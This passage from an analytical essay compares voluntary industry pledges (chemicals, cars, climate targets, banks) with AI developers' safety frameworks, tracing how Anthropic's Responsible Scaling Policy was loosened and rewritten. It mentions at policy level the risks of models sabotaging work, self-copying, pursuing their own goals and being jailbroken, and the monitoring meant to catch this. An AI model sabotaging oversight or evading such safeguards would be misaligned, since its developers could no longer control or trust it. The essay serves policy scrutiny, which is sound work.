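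The companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by less than 2. When King and Lenox looked only at changes as companies joined or left, the link between membership and slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

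This comparison is weakened by the fact that companies chose whether to join. If those whose pollution was hardest to fix were most likely to join, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join without directly affecting emissions from the owner's plant in Louisiana. They found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no difference on average, and an increase of 7% to 9% in some calculations of air pollution relative to plant size.

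It does seem to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that avoided losses of $180 million a year. The results for accidents and emissions probably differ because members followed the code where it was in their own interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

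Critics had long blamed the lack of outside checks. By 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents.

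Andrew King became more hopeful. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), he cites newer work suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce the toxic waste they generate. But the certification studies test more directly whether outside checks helped. Their result is unsurprising if the code still set no level of emissions, because an auditor can truthfully certify that a company has a pollution programme even if it achieves little. Outside audits of AI safety frameworks will have the same problem unless the frameworks contain standards as definite as Larch's 100 hours of testing.

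### The carmakers' 140 grams

European carmakers made a much more definite promise in 1998, when their association, ACEA, committed its members to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average had been 186 grams in 1995, according to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach 140 grams by 2009, and the European Commission formally recognised the commitments (Council of the European Union, 2008).

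Anyone could check this promise, since the Commission published the figures every year. But each association had promised an average across its members, so no single company had its own target. A company that paid for cleaner engines would have had to charge more or earn less, while its rivals went on selling heavier and more powerful cars.

The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results in grams per kilometre:

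| Association | 2000 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European makers (140 due in 2008) | 169.2 | 157.0 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese makers (140 due in 2009) | 179.6 | 159.5 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean makers (140 due in 2009) | 184.2 | 161.1 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

The European makers missed by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers missed by less than 3, with a recession to help them.

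The campaign group Transport & Environment reported in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that it was already clear by 2006 that the European industry would fail to meet its pledge, and that this failure inspired the binding law that followed. The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would legislate. European makers then cut emissions almost as much in two years (11.9 grams) as they had in the previous seven (12.2 grams). The coming law does not explain all of this reduction. Transport & Environment also points to record oil prices and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide, and the Commission to the financial crisis and subsidies for scrapping old cars.

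The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a limit of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with 95 grams to follow in 2020. Each maker now had its own target and paid a penalty for exceeding it. The 130-gram limit was weaker than the EU's earlier aim of 120 grams by 2012, but the average new car fell below it in 2013, two years early, at least in laboratory tests.

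From 2025, the EU required each carmaker's average CO2 emissions from new cars to be 15% below the 2021 level, with a penalty of €95 per car for every gram per kilometre over the limit. Electric cars sold more slowly than expected, and carmakers warned of fines in the billions. In spring 2025 the EU let them average their emissions over 2025 to 2027 rather than meet the target each year. A carmaker with a limit of 94 grams that sold a million cars averaging 100 grams in 2025 would have owed €570 million under the old rule. Under the new rule, it owes nothing if it averages 91 grams in each of the next two years.

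In principle this delays compliance without lowering the standard, because the maker has to make up for the extra emissions later. It was still unfair to companies that had prepared for 2025, just as a delay for Caterpillar would have been unfair to Cummins. So a binding law can be loosened too, but the carmakers needed a public vote to loosen this one, and the limit itself stayed the same.

### Targets that disappeared

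Corporate climate targets also usually have a number and a date, but no regulator publishes the results. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies that had set emission targets for 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets, 88 (8%) reported missing them, and 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on the target or moved it to a later date.

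In 2017, the Finnish airline Finnair promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Most of the companies that reported no result probably missed their targets. The researchers could estimate results for 117 of them, those with targets for their total emissions, and estimated that 63% had missed. Only 12% of the companies that reported a result had missed. If the 63% rate held for all 320 silent companies, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have missed their targets, more than three times the number that admitted it.

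Companies that missed their targets faced few consequences. Lu and her colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed, and only 16 of those companies plainly reported the failure. The press covered three of the 88 and none of the targets that disappeared. The researchers found no significant effect from missing a target on share prices, shareholder proposals or environmental ratings. New targets, by contrast, received wide coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favourably.

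The 61% success rate may not be very reassuring either. Richard Heede, who directs the Climate Accountability Institute, told Columbia News Service that such commitments are often modest. The pandemic also cut many companies' emissions in 2020 without any effort by them. AI developers' promises at least get more scrutiny, because only a dozen companies have published frameworks and researchers read each new version closely.

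### BP and the banks

The oil company BP publicly weakened and then dropped its pledge to cut oil and gas production. In 2020 it said it would cut production by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030 and put far more money into renewable energy. In February 2023 it reduced the planned cut to 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut, raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year, and reduced planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year.

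Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had pushed up energy prices, so BP gave up more profit on each barrel it left in the ground. Its shares lagged behind its rivals', and Elliott Management, an investment firm known for pressing companies to change course, bought a stake. Some shareholders objected to the retreat, but the most influential wanted BP to earn more. BP had kept its promise for as long as managers could present it as a good business plan.

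The United Nations helped to launch the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. Its members pledged to bring their lending into line with net zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. Republican politicians in the United States accused them of boycotting oil companies and possibly breaking competition law. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to aim for 1.5°C of warming, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. The alliance closed in October 2025. Many of the banks said they would keep their own targets, but they no longer had a common standard.

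Competition law also limited Responsible Care. King and Lenox note that it often prevents industry associations from punishing members who break a collective agreement. AI developers that agreed with each other to slow down might face the same obstacle, even if they had good reasons.

### How a threat of regulation works

Economists have a simple explanation for why the carmakers moved faster when a law was coming. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997; journal version 1998) models a company bargaining with a regulator and shows that the company will generally do more voluntarily the more likely legislators are to force it to act if it doesn't.

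Suppose a company can cut 50 tonnes of pollution for $2.5 million or 100 tonnes for $10 million. In general, its cost in millions of dollars is the square of the tonnes cut, divided by 1,000. If talks fail, there is some chance of a law that requires the full 100 tonnes. The company will accept any voluntary deal that costs less than the law's expected cost.

| Chance of a law | Most the company will spend | Tonnes it will cut |
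|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 |
| 25% | $2.5 million | 50 |
| 50% | $5 million | 71 |
| 80% | $8 million | 89 |
| Certain | $10 million | 100 |

The amount the company will spend is proportional to the threat of a law. The tonnes it cuts rise more slowly, because each additional tonne costs more than the last. A voluntary deal can also be cheaper to carry out, since the company chooses its own methods. If that saves a fifth of the cost, an 80% chance of a law is enough to get the full 100 tonnes.

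These are the most the company would agree to, and a regulator who bargains badly will get less. The company may also sign and then not deliver. Glachant (2004) adds this possibility in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. In his model, the only punishment for breaking the promise is a law that comes later, after the company has lobbied to weaken it.

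Suppose the company expects to spend $1.6 million on lobbying to get the law's required cut down to 80 tonnes, and $6.4 million on making that cut. Breaking its promise would then cost it $8 million later. A patient company that values a future dollar at 90 cents would spend up to $7.2 million now to avoid this, enough to cut 85 tonnes, more than the law would have required. An impatient company that values a future dollar at 50 cents would spend only $4 million, enough to cut 63 tonnes. If it had promised 80 tonnes, it would break the promise, having signed only to delay the law. A company fighting to stay ahead of its rivals this year is likely to be impatient.

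When a pledge covers a whole industry, each company may also hope that the others will do enough to prevent regulation. In the theory Dawson and Segerson present in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003), a core of companies can do the work while the rest take advantage of them. King and Lenox feared much the same in Responsible Care.

The model also helps to explain what happened to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, where American banks had more to fear from politicians if they kept their promise than if they dropped it. The new AI laws might instead give AI developers reason to fear breaking their promises, provided that developers expect governments to enforce and tighten those laws.

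### When voluntary programmes work

Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Xepapadeas (2004) gives the example of the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies facing the threat of legislation to reduce their releases of 17 priority toxic chemicals. Releases fell sharply, though researchers have disputed how much of the fall the programme caused. Rewards can have some of the same effect as threats. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a programme in which companies certified as clean could delay inspections and possible fines.

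The carmakers' promise had some value too. New cars' average emissions fell by 28 grams between 1995 and 2007, before any binding limit applied, and legislators could hardly have passed a law as quickly as the industry made its commitment. Whether the promise helped overall depends on what Europe would have done without it. Drivers got cleaner cars ten years early if Europe would otherwise have done nothing, but the promise gave the industry a decade of delay if Europe would otherwise have passed a law in about 2000.

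A voluntary programme can also benefit its members more than the public. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care reduced how much one member's troubles hurt the rest of the industry, and King reports that it raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. Those gains may have paid for safer plants, but the companies would have received them even if they had done nothing about pollution.

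The strongest case comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its inspectors knew the industry from the inside, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind them. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

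Rees also pointed out that the industry had few companies and that regulation had reduced competition among them. AI has few leading developers too, but they compete fiercely, and one could gain customers by reporting a rival's weak safeguards to a regulator. An inspection body for AI would therefore need staff who do not answer to any one developer, and a regulator able to act on what they find.

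## Anthropic's pledge to pause and how it was rewritten

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. The policy has gone through nine versions since. Anthropic keeps the old ones online, so readers can trace what happened to its promise to hold back any model that the company could not yet make safe. The promise lasted through the first four versions, with growing exceptions, and Anthropic removed it in the fifth.

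### The 2023 promise and its escape clause

The first version matched more capable models with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models Anthropic was already selling. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and it required much stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover. It pledged to pause training or delay release if a model needed safeguards that were not yet in place.

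Anthropic knew even then that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, such as making a model robust against misuse by governments. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the danger would be clear and governments would help.

The 2023 policy had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, in October 2024, set a much lower bar, which an ordinary competitor could meet. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate them. Anthropic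 had not invoked the clause by the time of the 2026 rewrite.

### Looser tests and narrower security

With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted four small failures to follow the first version. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company then rewrote several of the rules it had missed. It required regular testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. The first version had also required tests that would give early warning, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic said nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence, so it would instead argue that each model was far enough from the threshold.

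Other changes in the same version reduced what Anthropic had to do. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but under version 2.0 it would trigger more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic also stopped promising that its ASL-2 security would resist "distillation" attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the two texts, the 2023 policy was meant to prevent both theft and a model escaping by itself, while the new one dealt only with theft. But version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research and required written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

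Anthropic made two further changes just before it had to meet ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time its models reached the current one. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

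Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards eight days later. It had argued that a weapons disaster would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It had also argued that few employees could steal the model. But one insider could give everyone an unguarded model by stealing the weights and publishing them. The published record does not show whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard, but narrowing the requirement so soon before meeting it makes the question reasonable.

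### The safeguards Anthropic did switch on

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the same month, it was unsure whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it put the safeguards in place. They included real-time filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, looser limits for vetted customers, and a process for responding to new jailbreaks.

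Anthropic later wrote that it had done this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no figure. Much of the burden fell on staff. Teams with different managers and priorities had to build the filters into products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and decide whom to exempt. One of the policy's original designers, who later joined Anthropic to advise on it, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, but is unsure that this was the best use of the effort.

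This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, though it comes from inside the company. It also shows Anthropic keeping a promise whose consequences it could bear, which leaves open whether it would keep one that threatened more than it could withstand.

### Version 3.0

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to a different threshold, the point at which a model could fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic's policy required a written argument about the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for its strongest new models. In effect, it did much of the required work without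 declaring that the threshold had been reached.

Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do:

| What models can do | What Anthropic still promises alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
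| Help expert teams make new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | ASL-3-strength protection over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models will not do so |
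| Speed up AI research dramatically | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' values, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that neither hostile states nor insiders, up to the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own |

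Only the first row kept a definite standard that Anthropic had already met. In the last row, the company promises a good deal of work but no level of safety. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the right-hand column unilaterally.

Two conditional promises replaced the general promise to pause. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's protection is worse than theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development.

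Suppose that Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, adopts this policy and builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Larch can protect the weights from criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service. Two rivals are three months behind, and neither publishes much about its security. Under Anthropic's older policy, Larch would have had to secure the model or stop, unless it invoked the escape clause. Under the new one it can go ahead, because it has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that its rivals are safe. A company in a close race with secretive competitors will usually be in this position, so the conditional promises are least likely to apply when competition is most intense.

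Anthropic also redefined its research thresholds. It previously had one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It moved the concern behind the lower threshold, that a model might act against its makers, to the row on sabotage.

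### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

In place of the pledge, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. In it, Anthropic must explain how much risk remains after safeguards and why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case for doing so relies heavily on the risk that rivals are creating anyway, they also need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

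Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not properly judge its conclusions. The reviewers see an almost complete text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their comments, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. They can disagree in public but cannot stop a release, so they are more like auditors than like the California hearing boards that grant variances.

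The other document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These resemble the paperwork milestones GAO warned about at the nuclear sites. A harder goal was to build an internal system that finds more jailbreaks than everyone in the company's "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had only moderate confidence of meeting this goal by 1 January 2027, but met it on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged the result itself, by comparing its system with bounties that ran from April to September. The updates page also preserves the original wording and target date, which the Energy Department often failed to do.

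### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified the research threshold. A model would now cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could double the pace of progress, fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay to training Anthropic's next model.

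Later that month, version 3.2 strengthened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, widened the threshold for new weapons to include those about as harmful as COVID-19, where the old one required far greater damage. But it also requires a more capable model, which must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, where before it only had to help a team significantly.

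Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and made the research threshold harder to meet. In April, Anthropic had compared the pace of progress only with what it would expect without AI's help. It now also compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Suppose that, without AI, progress would have slowed to half its old speed because the easy improvements had run out, and that AI keeps it at the old speed. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, which could have met the April test but does not meet the July one. The trend must also now seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April this only had to be possible.

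Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might just continue. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but the change came a week before the date the next Risk Report would cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does at least list the new threshold among the changes since the previous report.

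The table sorts the main changes that loosened or replaced a promise, along with the large promise that Anthropic kept. It leaves out additions such as the Trust's new powers.

| Date | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three | Postponed |
| October 2024 | An argument that the model is far from danger replaced the sixfold margin | Substituted, with Anthropic as judge |
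| October 2024 | Escape clause extended from emergencies to careless rivals | Lowered |
| October 2024 | End of the ASL-2 promise to resist distillation attacks | Withdrawn |
| March 2025 | A promise to review all thresholds replaced the promise to have the next level's tests ready | Lowered |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covered any sophisticated insiders | Lowered |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards switched on | Kept, to the narrowed standard |
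| February 2026 | End of the general promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | Withdrawn, apart from two conditional cases |
| February 2026 | Risk Reports replaced the one-off argument about misaligned models | Substituted |
| May 2026 | New weapons threshold covered more weapons but needed a more capable model | Partly lowered |
| July 2026 | Research threshold harder to reach | Lowered |
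| July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports went to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Lowered |

Some of these judgments are debatable. Only one row involves a date, whereas at Hanford and in the sewer cases, deadlines slipped first and standards usually held. An if-then promise has few deadlines to move, because a safeguard is due when the model arrives. A developer can honestly postpone the safeguard only by postponing the model, which Anthropic had promised to do and came to think unwise.

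### The argument for dropping the pledge

Anthropic first argues that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace. Critics replied that a careful developer stops being careful when it speeds up to keep up with a reckless competitor. They also asked why the escape clause was not enough, since Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It could have waited until a rival forced it to use the clause, and then told the public that its models were no longer safe by its own standard.

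The adviser concedes that waiting would not obviously have been wrong, but says staff needed to know which safety work to do now and planning for unreachable goals was distorting their choices. This is a good reason to publish a roadmap of achievable goals, but a weaker one for giving up the pledge at the same time.

Some critics and the adviser also disagree about what a lone pause would achieve. The critics thought a pause would be a credible alarm, and that Anthropic was showing its rivals that it would be the first to defect. The adviser thinks that certain companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would have looked deluded in the politics of early 2026. No leading developer had tried a long pause, so both sides were guessing. Critics added that the people deciding this for Anthropic would gain financially if the company carried on.

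Another claim was that the later safeguards were out of reach. The company's leaders thought models might cross the next thresholds within about two years. Anthropic quoted a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth level for the most dangerous models, so the quotation does not show that its recommendations are impossible to meet. The adviser, who wanted the rewrite, does believe that protecting the weights from state-backed attackers in time would have meant pausing, perhaps for years.

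Anthropic's pledge was never a consent decree, but the courts' test for changing one is a useful comparison. A city that foresaw the problem when it signed a decree has a heavy burden to justify changing it. Anthropic did foresee that some safeguards would be too much for one company. It says it misjudged the politics, since Washington had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. That change was real, but a judge would still ask whether the new terms went further than it required. Anthropic could have made only the safeguards that needed government help conditional on getting it, and kept its pledge for the rest.

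Anthropic's argument is strongest on the temptation to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, which Williams and Freund described. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were out before it ended. When the evidence is that unclear and declaring a threshold crossed means a pause of unknown length, a company will be tempted not to declare it.

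One way to deal with this is to remove the penalty. Another is to let someone else decide, as California does when a factory claims it cannot comply. An outside panel would have faced the same unclear evidence, but it would not have lost customers by finding that the threshold had been crossed. The adviser objects to outside review on practical grounds, because in early 2026 the idea was new and suitable reviewers were scarce.

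Finally, on honesty, Williams and Freund think it is better to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Another critic compared publishing recommendations without following them to preaching veganism while eating meat.

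Others felt misled. One outside critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. The adviser was surprised at how few specific examples critics gave, and wishes the first version had not sounded so much like a unilateral commitment. But that impression came from the text as well as from conversations, since Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without protection.

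The adviser also denies that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, because the rewrite took a year of effort. The policy was hard to change, but all the obstacles were inside Anthropic. The board had to approve the change in consultation with the Trust. Nobody who had relied on the pledge had a say, whereas Cummins could file a brief when Caterpillar wanted to change its promise.

### A threshold met in November 2026

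The first good test of the argument about incentives came nine months after the rewrite. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

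The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold yearly gain from the policy's example, that would mean about a 76-fold gain, while the threshold requires 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

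Anthropic's willingness to declare the threshold met gives some support to the claim that companies are more candid when candour has milder consequences. This evidence is imperfect because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things, and Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach four months earlier. The declaration also brought much less protection than it once would have. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to apply the next level of safeguards to models that crossed a comparable line, or stop. Under version 3.4, it must carry out its research, logging and testing plans, and get outside reviews of heavily redacted reports on such models.

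Anthropic would have to pause only if one of the two conditional promises applied, and outsiders have little way to check whether either does. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts for future models, saying they could help other developers move faster. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

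## How other AI developers' commitments fared

Few AI developers have documented their promises as fully as Anthropic, so comparisons rely partly on outsiders who score companies from public documents. The most systematic of these assessments covers the promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues asked 30 yes-or-no questions about each company, such as whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched only what the company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. Two team members separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 363 of them, about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

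The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%, though the abstract of the published paper gives 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30, and Anthropic scored 24. Apple scored lowest, with 4, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
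| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Have testers attack models before release | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% |

Wang and colleagues give the companies' score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. It is the lowest score by either figure. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero, while the table of answers gives it full marks. Without Palantir's three points, the total falls from 11 out of 48 to 8 out of 48, or 17%.

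### Did the expensive promises score lower?

Protecting weights is probably the most expensive promise on the list, because it takes specialist staff and slows researchers' work. Its low score therefore fits the idea that companies neglect the promises that cost most. But Wang and colleagues did not estimate costs, and the rest of the ranking fits the idea badly. A large company can easily afford to pay outsiders who report flaws, yet that promise came second from last. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would not be very expensive. The high score for marking content is also misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

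Self-interest explains the pattern better than cost does. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only five published the results of safety evaluations, although the same promise covers both. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum for exchanging information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by letting its AI Safety Institute test their models.

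A company that guards its weights well also has good reason not to publish the details, and it would score zero in the study. Some signatories do little model development, so they have few weights to guard. Other scores were generous. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child abuse material. The study is good evidence that companies disclosed little about a promise they had made in public, but weak evidence about whether expense was the reason.

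### What each developer will do if a rival cuts corners

Unlike the White House promises, safety frameworks often contain conditions about competitors, and Anthropic was one of several developers with an escape clause. The table summarizes the position of four other developers. It draws on the latest framework versions that reviewers examined for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and on OpenAI's newer legal document.

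| Developer | Document | If a rival proceeds without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI may loosen its own requirements, on four conditions |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | The rule against releasing a model that is too risky has no exception for rivals |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Security levels are recommendations, and reviewers consider the earlier pledge to pause void |
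| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April 2026 | A rival's release could change how Meta classifies its own model |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | xAI has tied no particular safeguard to its thresholds, so there is little to loosen |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

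1. confirm that the risks in the wider world had really changed;
2. admit publicly that it was making an adjustment;
3. judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions help somewhat, particularly the second, since a company may be more reluctant to retreat if it has to announce it. But the third and fourth get easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get weaker. Suppose Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, has filters that stop testers for 100 hours, and a rival releases an equally capable model with filters that stop them for 5. Anyone who wants weapons advice can now get it from the rival. Larch could cut its own filters to 10 hours, argue truthfully that it had added little to the overall risk, and still be twice as protective as the rival. Every other developer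 with the same clause could do the same. The least careful company would then set the standard for all of them, and customers of the careful companies would lose most of the protection they had been promised.

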